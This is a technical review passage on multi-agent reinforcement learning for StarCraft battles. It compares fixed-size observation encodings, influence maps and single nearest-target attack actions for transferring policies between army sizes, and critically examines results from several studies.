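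Each unit beyond the sight range counts as 0.05, so twenty hidden Zerglings in one direction add up to 1.0, the same as a single Zergling touching the agent. Again, only the maximum distinguishes the two cases. The 0.05 also gives the agent some information about how many units it can't see. SMAC doesn't allow that during play, so a version for SMAC would have to count hidden units as zero.

The summary has two advantages over a padded list for transfer. It doesn't depend on how the game numbers the units, and even a small battle can train all of its weights if units appear in every direction. Unfamiliar values remain a problem, because a sum over 60 enemies can be far larger than any sum over six. Shao and colleagues divide each input by its maximum, but for a sum the maximum depends on the size of the army. Using a separate maximum for each battle would keep the inputs in a familiar range,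 but the same number would stand for different forces. A single maximum for all battles would avoid this, though large armies would still produce new values.

### From Zealots to Zerglings, and from 5 Marines to 40

Shao and colleagues first trained three Goliaths, walking machines with long-range guns, against six Zealots. The team won no games for 1,400 episodes and reached a 100% win rate after about 3,000. They then used its weights as the starting point for training three Goliaths against 20 Zerglings. The transferred team won several games at the beginning of training and reached 100% by the end of its 4,000 episodes. A team trained from scratch won no games until episode 1,800 and was still below 60% after 4,000.

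Both results in this comparison use the same encoding, and the gap between them is large. The tactics were also well suited to transfer, because Zealots and Zerglings both fight at close range and Goliaths can beat either by shooting, retreating and shooting again. The trained units did this in all scenarios. The result shows weak transfer, because the comparison doesn't count the 4,000 training episodes against Zealots. A team trained from scratch for 8,000 episodes might have caught up. The learning team also had three units throughout, so only the number and type of enemies changed.

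The Marine experiments changed the size of both armies. Shao and colleagues trained one policy for 10 Marines against 13 Zerglings and another for 20 against 30, starting each on three easier battles. The policies won 97% and 92.4% of their games in these final battles, while platinum-level human players won less than half of their games in each scenario. But a script that just attacks the closest enemy won 87% at 20 against 30. The experiments also did not include training the same network from scratch, so the curriculum's effect is unknown.

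They then tested both policies in eight other battles without further training.

| Policy trained up to | Test battle (Marines vs Zerglings) | In its curriculum? | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 vs 13 | 5 vs 6 | yes | 80.5% |
| 10 vs 13 | 8 vs 10 | yes | 95% |
| 10 vs 13 | 8 vs 12 | yes | 85% |
| 10 vs 13 | 10 vs 15 | no | 81% |
| 20 vs 30 | 10 vs 12 | yes | 99.4% |
| 20 vs 30 | 15 vs 20 | yes | 98.2% |
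| 20 vs 30 | 20 vs 25 | yes | 99.8% |
| 20 vs 30 | 40 vs 60 | no | 80.5% |

Only two of the eight battles were new, so only those two test zero-shot transfer. The result with 40 Marines is more impressive, because the policy won four out of five games even though both armies were twice as large as any it had trained on. A padded network with room for 20 Marines and 30 Zerglings could not have played that battle.

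The encoding let the policy run in a much larger battle without its performance collapsing, but it's unclear how much of that 80.5% comes from learning. The ratio of Marines to Zerglings was the same as in 20 against 30, and Shao and colleagues didn't run their scripts at 40 against 60. If attacking the closest enemy wins about as often there as it did at 20 against 30, the policy did no better than a fixed rule.

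### Counting units or measuring the nearest

Shao and colleagues didn't test which of their totals mattered for transfer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and Hobbs, 2024) makes a similar comparison for small spacecraft that fly around a larger one to inspect it. Each craft divides the space around it into either 8 or 100 regions and receives, for each region, either the number of other craft there or the distance to the nearest one. Dunlap and colleagues trained each version ten times with three craft and then tested it with one to five.

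Encoding the distance to the nearest craft transferred better than counting craft. With 100 regions and distances, the reward was the highest and stayed fairly steady from two craft to five. With 8 regions and distances, the reward rose as craft were added, eventually becoming second only to the version with 100 regions and distances. The versions that counted craft used increasing amounts of fuel as the group grew. One likely reason is that adding craft pushes a count outside the range seen in training, whereas the nearest distance usually stays within it. By the same reasoning, the maximum in Shao and colleagues' encoding should transfer better than the sum.

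The evidence for StarCraft is only indirect. With three or more craft, every version finished the inspection every time, including one that received no information about the others, so the encodings differed only in efficiency. A battle may also depend on numbers in a way an inspection does not, since a Marine should probably retreat from ten Zerglings but not from one, even if the nearest is equally close in both cases. The version with 100 regions also started out behind those with 8 and needed much more training before it overtook them.

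## Influence maps as fixed-size inputs

An influence map is a grid laid over the battlefield. Each unit adds a value to the cells around it, positive for one side and negative for the other, and the value shrinks with distance. The grid has the same number of cells whether it covers six Marines or fifty, so one network can take it as input in any scenario. It locates units far more precisely than the eight sectors of Shao, Zhu and Zhao, but the input contains thousands of numbers.

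### From game AI to MAIDRL and MAIDCRL

Influence maps come from game programming. *Modular Tactical Influence Maps*, a chapter for game developers, describes characters that use them to find a safe place to retreat, stand between enemies and vulnerable teammates, and avoid "piling on" when enough allies are already near a target. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-Based Scripts* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier uses in StarCraft, including predicting the winner of a battle and guiding unit movement.

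In the simplest of these uses, a programmer writes the rule that turns the map into a decision, such as moving to the nearby cell with the least enemy influence. *MAIDRL* (Harris and Liu, 2021) instead gives the map to a neural network, which learns the rule in training. Its agents receive local observations and a multi-agent influence map (MAIM), which sums the influence of all units on the battlefield. On SMAC scenarios, these agents did as well as or better than agents controlled by centralised and decentralised methods.

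*MAIDCRL* (Nipu, Liu and Harris, 2022) then added convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the grid and applies the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to a tight cluster of enemies does so anywhere on the map. Each convolutional layer in *MAIDCRL* has 32 filters of three by three cells. Both methods use an actor and a critic, and the comparison between them covers 31 random seeds with 1,600 episodes each.

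| Average episode reward | MAIDRL | MAIDCRL |
|---|---|---|
| 3m | 11.01 | 14.84 |
| 8m | 14.77 | 15.65 |
| 25m | 11.82 | 12.95 |
| 2s3z | 10.33 | 12.14 |

Convolution raised the average in all four scenarios, though the gain on 8m is small compared with standard deviations of almost 4. MAIDCRL found a winning strategy in all 31 runs on 3m, in 28 on 8m and in 18 on 2s3z. On average, its first win on 8m came after 950 episodes, compared with 1,200 for MAIDRL. Neither method found a winning strategy on 25m. A team can reach the averages of around 12 there without winning, since a losing team that kills 24 of the 25 enemies still scores at least 16.8.

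The MAIM has a fixed size, but that alone doesn't make a policy transferable. MAIDRL combined it with local observations, and in SMAC's standard format both these observations and the list of attack actions grow with the number of units.

### Building the encoding

Nipu and colleagues removed both obstacles in their transfer study by turning the local observation into an influence map as well and replacing the list of attacks with a single action, attacking the closest enemy.

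Each unit's influence depends on its relative health, its distance from the cell and a maximum range. Relative health runs from 0 to 1, so a Marine with 27 of its 45 hit points starts at 0.6. The influence decays with the inverse of the distance and stops at the maximum range. Enemies count as negative. Nipu and colleagues describe the calculation in words, and the most direct way to write it as a formula is

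M(c) = Σ s_u · h_u · g(d_uc), summed over all units u.

Here M(c) is the value of cell c, s_u is +1 if unit u is an ally and −1 if it is an enemy, h_u is the unit's relative health, and d_uc is its distance from the cell. The decay g(d) is 1/d up to the maximum range and 0 beyond it. Since 1/d is undefined at a distance of zero, the formula needs a rule for the cell the unit is in. The simplest is to set g to 1 for any distance below 1.

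For the local map, the sum covers the units within the agent's sight range of 9, and the agent itself is always at the centre. With k cells per unit of distance, the grid needs 9k cells on either side of the central one, so

side length = 18k + 1.

Nipu and colleagues tested grids of 19×19, 37×37 and 55×55, which have one, two and three cells per distance unit. On the 37×37 grid, an enemy 3.2 distance units east and 1.4 south is 6.4 cells east and 2.8 south, which rounds to 6 and 3. The grid therefore places the enemy at 3.0 and 1.5, a small error. The 19×19 grid would place it at 3 and 1, and rounding on that grid can shift any unit's position by up to 0.5 distance units in each direction.

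The second map, the MAIM, covers the whole battlefield with 64×64 cells and is the same for every agent. That size did best in the earlier work on MAIDCRL. A cell covers more ground on a larger battlefield, so the same pattern in the MAIM can mean a dense formation in one scenario and a loose one in another. The local map doesn't have this problem because the sight range is always 9.

The network also receives the agent's previous local observation and its last action. If the previous observation is a second 37×37 map, the maps alone contain 1,369 + 1,369 + 4,096 = 6,834 numbers. Without that second map, the total is 5,465. Nipu and colleagues don't give a total, and neither does the same research group's follow-up study, *Co-evolving Multi-Agent Transfer Reinforcement Learning via Scenario Independent Representation*, by Siddiqua, Liu and colleagues.

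Several other details are missing from both papers, and some of them would matter to anyone trying to reproduce the encoding:

- The maximum range of influence has no stated value, and the distance could be in cells or in the game's own units. If it is in cells, a finer grid makes each unit's influence fade over a shorter stretch of ground.
- Shields, unit types, weapon cooldowns and previous actions all appear among the features that go into the encoding, but a map built from health has no obvious place for them.
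- All features are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, yet enemies have negative influence. One way to reconcile the two would be to give an empty cell the value 0.5.
- An agent needs to know its own position to find itself in the MAIM, and the papers do not explain in what form it receives this.

The local map may not spread a unit's influence to other cells. Nipu and colleagues print a sample 19×19 map from the 8m scenario that marks allies with 1 and enemies with −1. If the local maps contain only such marks, units affect each other's values only when they share a cell.

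Siddiqua and colleagues also give two conflicting rules for the sign. They first describe enemy influence as negative, as in the earlier study, but they make allied influence negative when they build maps for two competing learners. Either rule works if training and play both use it. Under the formula above, switching which side is negative multiplies every cell by −1, so a policy trained with one rule and run with the other would treat its teammates as enemies.

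### Overlapping influence

A cell holds a single number, so very different situations can produce the same value. If a cell is at distance 2 from an ally with full health and distance 1 from an enemy with half health, the ally adds 1.0/2 = 0.5 and the enemy subtracts 0.5/1 = 0.5. The cell's value is then zero, the same as if no units were nearby.

A network that receives the whole map can still detect both units, because their influences don't cancel in the neighbouring cells. For example, the ally might be in cell 0 of a row and the enemy in cell 3, with influence that reaches at least five cells.

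| Cell | From the ally | From the enemy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ally) | 1.00 | −0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 (the enemy) | 0.33 | −0.50 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

The sharp drop between cells 1 and 3 shows that the two sides meet there. But the enemy's health is hard to read. The enemy's cell contains −0.17 although its health is 0.5, and the lowest value is one cell further on. The network can recover the 0.5 only by combining several cells to subtract the ally's contribution. With 8 or 25 units a side, each cell may contain a dozen contributions. SMAC's ordinary observation gives the same health as a separate number.

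The loss is permanent when units share a cell. If an ally and an enemy with equal health stand in the same cell, and distances are measured from the cell's centre, their contributions cancel everywhere and neither unit appears on the map. This is unlikely between Marines, which shoot from a distance, but it could happen in 2s3z, especially on a coarse grid, because Zealots fight at close range.

A cell's value is also ambiguous when it holds two allies. Two Marines at half health add up to 1.0, the same as one Marine at full health. But a wounded Marine does as much damage per shot as a healthy one, so the pair deals twice the damage. Summed health therefore reflects a group's durability reasonably well but its damage output poorly.

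Unit type is the most serious omission for mixed armies. A Stalker and a Zealot at full health both contribute 1.0, although the Stalker attacks from a distance and the Zealot has to be next to its target. Bai and colleagues avoided mixed teams in their experiments partly because the overall strength of such a team is hard to measure, which makes an influence map hard to design. A separate map for each type would record the distinction but add 1,369 inputs per type for the local view alone.

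Ignoring unit types could make transfer easier. A policy trained on Marines has no experience with a type flag for Stalkers, but a map of relative health gives it familiar-looking input. It can then apply what it has learned about approaching and retreating, though it can't adjust for enemies that are harmless at a distance. Omitting the type may therefore improve a policy's initial performance in a mixed battle but limit how good it can become.

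### A large input for a small battle

On 3m, which has six Marines, the standard observation has 30 numbers, while one local map and the MAIM together have 5,465, about 180 times as many. Siddiqua and colleagues use networks with 64 neurons in the first hidden layer, so that layer needs 1,920 weights for the standard observation and 349,760 for the two maps. The MAIM accounts for three quarters of the increase.

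Within SMAC, padding produces much smaller inputs than influence maps. Even a padded observation long enough for bane_vs_bane has only 336 numbers, about a sixteenth as many as the two maps. The advantages of influence maps are that each cell always stands for the same place, either relative to the agent or on the battlefield, and that the maps have no upper limit on the number of units.

Influence maps should also leave fewer weights untrained than padding does. Each input represents a place instead of a numbered unit, and three Marines that move around during training can reach many cells. Their influence also spreads to nearby cells, so with a range of three cells a single Marine affects 29 of them. But if the enemies on 3m always approach from one side, the weights for enemies on the other side still get little training.

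Larger armies can also push the values outside the range seen in training, as they do with sector summaries. On 3m, a cell at distance 2 from all three allied Marines has a value of 1.5. On 25m, a cell at the same distance from ten allies would have a value of 5.0, which never occurred when the policy was trained on 3m.

Nipu and colleagues flatten their maps, writing the rows of the grid one after another into a single list. A fully connected layer gives each entry its own weight and has no built-in information about which entries were neighbours, so it could learn just as well if the cells were shuffled in the same way for every game. It has to learn separately for each position on the map, even positions one cell apart, that three enemies close together are dangerous.

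Convolution builds in which cells are neighbours. For a single map, a layer with 32 filters of nine weights each has only 288 weights and 32 constants. Each filter learns from every part of the grid, which should be especially useful for transfer, since a filter trained on enemies in one corner also works in the others. Later layers can still depend on position, so convolution wouldn't entirely remove the problem of unfamiliar places. The MAIDCRL experiments support using convolution for learning within a scenario, but nobody in this line of work has compared flattened and convolutional maps for transfer.

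### Three resolutions compared

A finer grid separates units better but takes longer to learn from. To choose between the three sizes of local map, Nipu and colleagues trained teams from scratch on 3m, 8m and 25m, with 31 random seeds and 2,000 episodes for each combination of map size and scenario.

| Average episode reward | 19×19 | 37×37 | 55×55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 8.34 | 12.39 | 12.37 |
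| 8m | 9.29 | 11.74 | 8.74 |
| 25m | 6.42 | 7.45 | 8.32 |

The coarsest grid did clearly worse than 37×37 in every scenario. The two finer grids tied on 3m, 37×37 was three points ahead on 8m, and 55×55 was almost one point ahead on 25m. A finer grid has more overlaps to separate when 25 Marines crowd together, which would explain its advantage on 25m. If the teams never win that scenario, each kill is worth about 0.7 points, so the difference is roughly one more kill per game.

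Nipu and colleagues chose 37×37 because its performance was stable overall. It also had the highest single score in each scenario, with 20 on 3m and 8m and 15.97 on 25m, where the best score with 55×55 was 11.90. The choice is defensible, since 37×37 has the highest average across the three scenarios and less than half as many inputs as 55×55. But its performance was stable only on 8m and 25m. On 3m, its standard deviation of 5.21 was the largest of the three sizes. Siddiqua and colleagues later wrote that 37×37 "yielded the highest performance", but it didn't have the highest average on 25m.

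The standard deviations are hard to interpret. For 37×37 on 25m, Nipu and colleagues give a minimum of 4.93, a maximum of 15.97, an average of 7.45 and a standard deviation of 1.28. But 31 runs with that minimum, maximum and average would have a standard deviation of at least 1.6. The reported figure must measure something other than the spread between those runs, so it can't be used to judge whether a gap of one point is real.

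The training was also short. At 100 timesteps per episode, 2,000 episodes would be 200,000 timesteps, a fiftieth of what Samvelyan and colleagues gave QMIX on 25m. A grid with 3,025 cells could easily need more training than that to improve results. Siddiqua and colleagues nevertheless kept the 37×37 grid for experiments of up to 80 million steps with a different learning algorithm, and did not report a new comparison of grid sizes.

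Judging by the same numbers, the fixed-size encoding may have lowered performance. MAIDRL averaged 14.77 on 8m and 11.82 on 25m, while the best of the three grids reached 11.74 and 8.32. The new encoding did better than MAIDRL only on 3m, and MAIDCRL scored higher than it in all three scenarios with fewer training episodes. Nipu and colleagues also changed the attack action and the network, so the local observation may not account for the whole gap. Still, a policy that transfers well from a weak starting point may end up no better than one trained from scratch with a richer input.

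Nipu and colleagues had settled on 37×37, but their from-scratch baseline for 25m has the same average, minimum, maximum and standard deviation as the 55×55 run. This affects the transfer results too.

### Semi-centralised execution

The local map uses only what the agent can observe. The MAIM also includes units far beyond the agent's sight range, and the agents use it while they play. Siddiqua and colleagues call this centralised training with semi-centralised execution, in which the learning algorithm has complete information during training and the agents get an abstracted summary of it during the game.

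Each agent still chooses its own action, so the MAIDCRL paper can describe the decisions as completely decentralised. But SMAC's rules also forbid agents to share observations in test games, so the MAIM would break those rules even if it included only the enemies that some teammate can see. Compressing the state into a grid makes it less precise, but the grid still contains information from outside each agent's own view.

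A Marine with the MAIM can detect an approaching group of enemies before any of them enters its sight range, and it can move toward a part of the battle it can't see. An ordinary QMIX agent can do neither, so comparing the two doesn't separate the quality of the learning method from the value of the extra information. *SC-MAIRL* (Brackett, Liu and Liu, 2023) reports that its method, which is also semi-centralised and uses influence maps, outperformed MAPPO on several measures in one of SMAC's hardest scenarios. If the MAPPO agents had only local observations, as is usual, part of that lead could come from the extra information.

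The extra information is probably more useful in some scenarios than in others. The blind policies of Ellis and colleagues did well on 2s3z, so seeing the whole battlefield can't be essential there. It might matter more on 25m, where the armies are large enough that units at one end of the line may not see those at the other.

Nipu and colleagues don't test transfer with the local map alone. They compare transferred policies with policies trained from scratch on the same inputs. This comparison is fair because both have the MAIM, but it doesn't show whether the transferred skill depends on the MAIM. A version without it would comply with SMAC's rules on information, need only a quarter as many inputs, and avoid the question of how to handle battlefields of different sizes. If it transferred nearly as well, there would be little reason to keep the larger map.

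Semi-centralised execution is legitimate outside a benchmark, where a commander with a drone overhead might well be able to send a rough map to every unit. But the agents then depend on this information, and a policy trained with the MAIM might do badly if the map arrived late or not at all.

### A battle in 24 bits

Bai and colleagues (2026) compress the battlefield much further. They also start with an influence map, on which each Marine affects a seven-by-seven square of cells. The value is 16 in the centre and falls to 9, 4 and 1 in the surrounding rings, and enemy values are negative. They then colour the map by value and count how often each level of red, green and blue occurs. Eight bits per colour make a 24-bit code with about 16.8 million possible values.

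The code records how many cells have each colour, but not where they are. Moving or turning the whole battle leaves the code nearly unchanged. This is intentional, because the right tactics shouldn't depend on whether the enemy is to the north or to the east. To reduce the number of states further, the program treats a new code as an existing one if they differ by no more than a set threshold.

With so few states, the method can use tables instead of a neural network to store the expected reward of each choice in each state. It looks up the code in an upper table to choose how many groups the team should split into, and uses lower tables to choose a scripted tactic for each group, such as attacking the nearest enemy. The code can leave out directions and targets because the scripts determine them. Without that information, the code would not help a network choose between moving north and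 moving south.

The experiments used six scenarios that Bai and colleagues built, four with 4 Marines a side and two with 8. Three are copies of the other three with the two sides' starting positions swapped. The new method won at least 98.5% of its test games in five scenarios and 92.5% in the other, a battle with 8 Marines a side. MAPPO won every test game in all six.

These battles are easy, since even the weakest method compared won 87% of its games. Bai and colleagues therefore also report a final score. Their method scored higher than MAPPO in two scenarios (49.0 against 22.3, and 78.1 against 64.5) and lower in the other four. In the battle where the win rate was 92.5%, it scored 47.2 against MAPPO's 74.4. Bai and colleagues attribute the method's unstable results in the more complex scenarios mainly to the code, which becomes less accurate when it has to distinguish many different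 situations.

Their ablation, in which they removed parts of the method one at a time, gives a mixed picture of the code's value. Here are the test win rates in the two scenarios with 8 Marines a side:

| Version | First scenario | Mirror version |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.5% | 92.5% |
| Groups, no influence-map code | 89.0% | 48.5% |
| Influence-map code, no groups | 85.7% | 22.1% |
| Neither | 84.5% | 37.0% |

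In the mirror version, adding the code raised the win rate from 48.5% to 92.5% when the team could split into groups. Without groups, the win rate was lower with the code (22.1%) than without it (37.0%), but results varied so much between runs that this could be due to chance. The code seems useful mainly for deciding how to divide the team.

The format could in principle transfer between scenarios, because the code has 24 bits for any number of units and the upper table chooses a degree of splitting between 0 and 1 instead of a fixed number of groups. But Bai and colleagues report no test in which tables trained with 4 Marines a side play with 8. They describe deploying the trained model on the original and mirror maps, but they also report training results for each mirror map, and both versions have the same number of units. The study is therefore evidence that a very small summary can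 be enough to learn from, but it does not show whether policies transfer between armies of different sizes.

Such a transfer could well fail. Eight Marines colour more of the map than four, so many of the codes in the larger battle would probably be new. A neural network can guess at an unfamiliar input by treating it like similar ones, but a table has entries only for codes that have already occurred. The threshold for merging similar codes would have to be loose enough to match the new codes to existing entries without merging battles that call for different tactics.

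## One attack action in place of a list of enemies

An influence map gives the network an input of fixed length, but a standard SMAC network also has one output for each enemy. Nipu and colleagues replace those outputs with a single action that always attacks the closest enemy, so the network has the same actions in every battle. An agent can still decide when to shoot, but it can no longer choose its target.

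### From one output to a target

If SMAC's other actions stay as they are, the network has seven outputs: four moves, stop, the "do nothing" of dead units, and attack. When an agent chooses to attack, a short piece of code between the network and the game compares the distances to the enemies and sends an ordinary SMAC attack command for the closest one:

target of agent a = the enemy e in R_a with the smallest distance d(a, e).

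R_a is the set of living enemies within the agent's shooting range. If it is empty, a mask can block the attack. The network does not need to output an enemy's ID number.

Nipu and colleagues don't explain what happens when the closest enemy is in sight but outside the shooting range, where SMAC doesn't allow attacks. They also give no rule for choosing between two equally close enemies. Picking the one with the lower ID would work, and ties should be too rare for this to matter much.

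Each agent has seven actions on 3m, 8m and 25m, compared with 9, 14 and 31 in the standard format. On 2c_vs_64zg, the number falls from 70 to 7. The agent's last action, which many networks take as an input, also shrinks to seven numbers. On 8m, the eight agents' actions can combine in about 5.8 million ways instead of 1.5 billion.

SMAC's rules forbid changes to the action space, but this code can count as part of the policy, as the local influence map can. It uses only distances that the agent already observes and sends only commands that SMAC allows.

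For transfer, a single attack action has a clear advantage over a padded list of enemies. In a padded network trained on 3m, the outputs for enemies 4 to 8 are never trained, so they are still random when the policy is moved to 8m. With nearest-target attack, every attack in training updates the same output, and 8m adds no new ones.

The change also affects how untrained agents explore. A Marine with 25 enemies in range has 30 valid actions in the standard format, so a random choice is an attack 83% of the time. With three enemies in range, this falls to 38%. With the single attack action, it is 17% in both cases, so random behaviour no longer depends on the number of enemies. However, untrained teams shoot less often and may take longer to learn that shooting is rewarded.

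### What an agent gives up

Nipu and colleagues argue that targeting the closest enemy "doesn't lose any valuable information", because the network has already received detailed spatial information as input. This is a fair point about the input, which is the same whatever the actions are, but the agent can no longer choose its target. Even if its map shows an enemy that is nearly dead, it can't shoot that enemy while a healthier one is closer.

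An agent with the full list of attacks can copy any nearest-target policy by always selecting the closest enemy's ID, but an agent with the single attack action can't choose a more distant target. Given the same observations, the best policy with the single action can therefore match the best policy with the full list but never beat it. The single action can still do better in practice, because training time is limited and a network with fewer options may learn faster.

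A small battle shows how being unable to choose a target can hurt a team. Three Marines face three enemy Marines, each directly opposite one of them. As before, each Marine has 45 hit points and each shot removes 6, so a kill takes eight shots. All units are in range, nobody moves, everyone fires at the same moment, and the enemies always shoot the closest Marine. Under nearest-target attack, each Marine shoots the enemy opposite it, but if the Marines can choose their targets, all three can focus fire on enemy 1, then enemy 2, then enemy 3.

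| After volley | Nearest target: enemies' health | Nearest target: own health | Focus fire: enemies' health | Focus fire: own health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27, 27, 27 | 27, 27, 27 | 0, 45, 45 | 27, 27, 27 |
| 6 | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9 | 0, 0, 45 | 27, 9, 9 |
| 8 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 9 | 27, 9, 0 |
| 9 | (over) | (over) | 0, 0, 0 | 27, 3, 0 |

With nearest-target attack, all six Marines die in the eighth volley. With focus fire, the team wins and two of its Marines survive. Focus fire wastes more damage (21 points against 9), but the enemies fire 18 shots instead of 24. Spreading damage evenly is inefficient because a Marine with 9 hit points left does as much damage as a healthy one.

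Marines can regain some choice of target by moving. If the enemies stand two distance units apart, the Marine on the left needs to step just over one unit to the right to make the middle enemy its closest. If the Marine on the right also steps inward, all three shoot the middle enemy. Once that enemy dies, the outer Marines go back to shooting different enemies unless the team shifts again. Siddiqua and colleagues report that their trained teams learned to focus fire, so the rule doesn't prevent it.

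An agent that picks its target by moving loses shooting time, because a Marine can't shoot while it moves. Focusing fire this way also gets harder as armies grow, because every Marine must be closer to the same enemy than to any other, and 25 Marines take up too much space to arrange this easily. Enemy movement can also change the target. If a healthy enemy moves slightly closer to the agent than a wounded one, the agent's next shot goes to the healthy enemy.

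The opposite problem appears when one enemy runs ahead of the others, since it may be the closest target for eight Marines at once. If it has only 6 hit points left, one shot kills it, and a volley from all eight wastes 42 of 48 points of damage. With the full list, seven of the Marines could shoot at other enemies in range, but the single action only lets them join in, wait or move.

### Healers and priority targets

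Against a mixed army, the closest enemy is often the wrong target. In the original StarCraft, a good tactic is to put Zealots in front of Dragoons, which shoot, so that the Zealots absorb the damage. An opponent that always attacks the closest unit will attack the Zealots and leave the Dragoons alone. The same tactic is possible with the Zealots and Stalkers in 2s3z. With a single attack action, the agents also can't choose between killing an enemy Medivac and killing the units it heals.

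Samvelyan and colleagues write that even in battles with one unit type, a team facing a larger army must consider the enemies' health to choose its targets well. This contradicts the idea that a single attack action loses nothing valuable, at least for scenarios such as 5m_vs_6m.

A Medivac on the learning side needs a different rule because it can't attack. Healing the most badly wounded teammate in range would make more sense than healing the closest one, which may be unhurt, and would still need only one output. As with SMAC's own target actions, the network's input would have to identify which unit it controls.

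Nipu and colleagues tested no scenario with a Medivac. They also ran no experiment that changes only the attack action, so none of their results measure how much the rule hurts performance. A simple, direct test would be to train two teams with the same influence maps, one with the single attack action and one with a separate attack for each enemy, and compare them on 5m_vs_6m and 2s3z.

### Evidence from scripted players

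Without that experiment, the best evidence comes from players that follow fixed rules. Samvelyan and colleagues included one in their tests of SMAC that attacks the closest enemy with the whole team until that enemy dies, then moves on to the next closest. The table compares this player's win rates with those of QMIX in nine of the 14 scenarios.

| Scenario | Script | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 90% | 99% |
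| 1c3s5z | 81% | 97% |
| bane_vs_bane | 43% | 85% |
| 3s5z | 42% | 97% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 12% | 97% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 0% | 70% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 0% | 49% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 0% | 87% |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 0% | 100% |

The script also won no games in the other five scenarios, though QMIX won only 1% to 3% in three of those. The script's figures are averages over 1,000 games, while QMIX's are the best median from the last 250,000 timesteps of training, which slightly favors QMIX. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that SMAC requires more than naively focusing fire on the closest enemy.

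Nearest-target attack would not necessarily do as badly as the script, which plays differently. The script chooses one target for the whole team, can pick enemies that its units don't see, and sticks with a target until it is dead. With nearest-target attack, each unit has its own closest enemy and may switch at any time. The script therefore avoids spreading damage but is much more prone to overkill.

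The script also has no learned movement, and that alone can explain some of its zero win rates. 2s_vs_1sc has only one enemy, so the standard format and nearest-target attack have the same seven actions. The choice of target therefore can't explain why the script lost every game and QMIX won every game. In 3s_vs_5z the Stalkers have to kite the Zealots around the map, which the script can't do but an agent with nearest-target attack could learn.

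The script did best on 2s3z, the only mixed battle that Nipu and colleagues used. If attacking the closest enemy is good enough in any mixed battle, it is probably good enough in that one. So their results on 2s3z can't show that the rule would work on 3s5z, which adds just one Stalker and two Zealots to each side but where the script won less than half as often.

Churchill, Lin and Synnaeve (2017) tested a closer match to nearest-target attack in *An Analysis of Model-Based Heuristic Search Techniques for StarCraft Combat Scenarios*. In their attack-closest script for the original StarCraft, each unit attacks its own closest enemy if one is in range and otherwise walks toward the closest. They compared it with attack-weakest, which prefers the enemy with the fewest hit points, and with a version of attack-weakest that assigns no more shots than are needed to kill an enemy. They also tested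 a neural network that learned both where to move and which enemy to attack. Each player fought 1,000 battles against an opponent that attacks the closest unit, and a draw counted as half a win.

| Battle | Closest | Weakest | Weakest, no overkill | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Marines vs 5 | 94% | 96% | 83% | 100% |
| 15 Marines vs 16 | 81% | 10% | 68% | 79% |
| 2 Dragoons and 3 Zealots a side | 67% | 83% | 50% | 90% |
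| 15 Wraiths (flying units) vs 17 | 20% | 2% | 12% | 49% |

In the large Marine battle, attack-closest did about as well as a network that could choose any target, and the two-point difference could be chance. Churchill and colleagues think simple scripts are hard to beat in large ground battles because the units bump into one another, which hinders clever movement. In the mixed battle, attack-closest did clearly worse than both attack-weakest and the learned policy, as one would expect if it used its shots on the Zealots in front.

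Overkill explains much of attack-weakest's drop in score with 15 Marines, since preventing it raised the score from 10% to 68%. But the same change lowered the score in both small battles, where concentrated fire was more useful. Attacking the closest enemy spreads a large army's shots without a check for overkill, because units in different places have different closest enemies. Spreading shots is an advantage with 15 Marines, although it turned a win into a draw in the battle of three against three.

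The baselines in *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning* fit this pattern. With 10 Marines against 13 Zerglings, attacking the closest enemy won 41% of games and attacking the weakest won 23%. With 20 Marines against 30 Zerglings, they won 87% and 0%. A Zergling has 35 hit points, so 20 Marines all shooting the same one waste 71% of their damage.

Yet the network that Shao and colleagues trained also used attack-weakest as its only attack, and it won 97% and 92.4% of games in those battles. The second figure is for the battle with 20 Marines, where the script with the same target rule won 0%, and the improvement came from learning when to move and when to shoot. A script's bad result is therefore poor evidence against a learned policy with the same attack action. Shao and colleagues didn't train a version with attack-closest, so it's unknown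 which rule works better once the movement is good.

### Targeting habits in a larger battle

Having a choice of targets can also hurt transfer, because a team may learn to choose in a way that suits only the battle it trained in. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe such a case in *ACE*, where the agents choose one after another and each takes into account what the earlier ones have chosen. This makes it easy to coordinate targets, but the agents also use the whole team's observations, which SMAC doesn't allow during play.

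Li and colleagues ran one policy on armies of different sizes by using an encoding with slots for 10 allies and 11 enemies and placing the living units in random slots. Training on a small battle can then reach every slot, whereas ordinary padding leaves some attack outputs untrained. A team trained on 5m_vs_6m won about 40% of its games on 8m_vs_9m without further training.

The team's positioning carried over well. Its Marines still stood in a line and took turns drawing fire. But in 5m_vs_6m the best choice was for all five Marines to attack one enemy, and the transferred team still attacked one enemy when it had eight Marines. A team trained on 8m_vs_9m split its fire between two enemies. Li and colleagues attribute the transferred team's losses largely to this difference.

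Their explanation, that using eight Marines is wasteful because five can kill an enemy instantly, holds only if the enemy has already lost at least 15 hit points. Five shots remove only 30 of a full-health enemy's 45 hit points, and killing it in one volley takes all eight Marines. The best number of attackers therefore depends on the target's health as well as the size of the team, so always focusing fire or always splitting it will sometimes be wrong.

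Nearest-target attack can't transfer the skill of concentrating fire on one enemy, because the network never learned to pick targets. In a longer line of Marines, the shots would automatically spread across different enemies. This might make positioning skills easier to transfer, but where the units stand would determine how their fire is split, and that split could easily be wrong. Li and colleagues also base their case on examples of play, which don't show how many more games the units would have won with better targeting.

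### Other outputs of fixed size

Attack-weakest is just as compact as nearest-target attack and makes better use of health. Units with the same enemies in range choose the same target without communicating, which helps small teams but can hurt large ones. The rule needs a second criterion at the start of a battle, when every enemy has full health, and Churchill and colleagues use distance.

A network could have both actions, or one attack action for each broad class of enemy. The number of outputs would still be the same in every scenario, and the agent would regain some choice of target. Networks that score every enemy with shared weights let the agent choose any enemy, however many there are.

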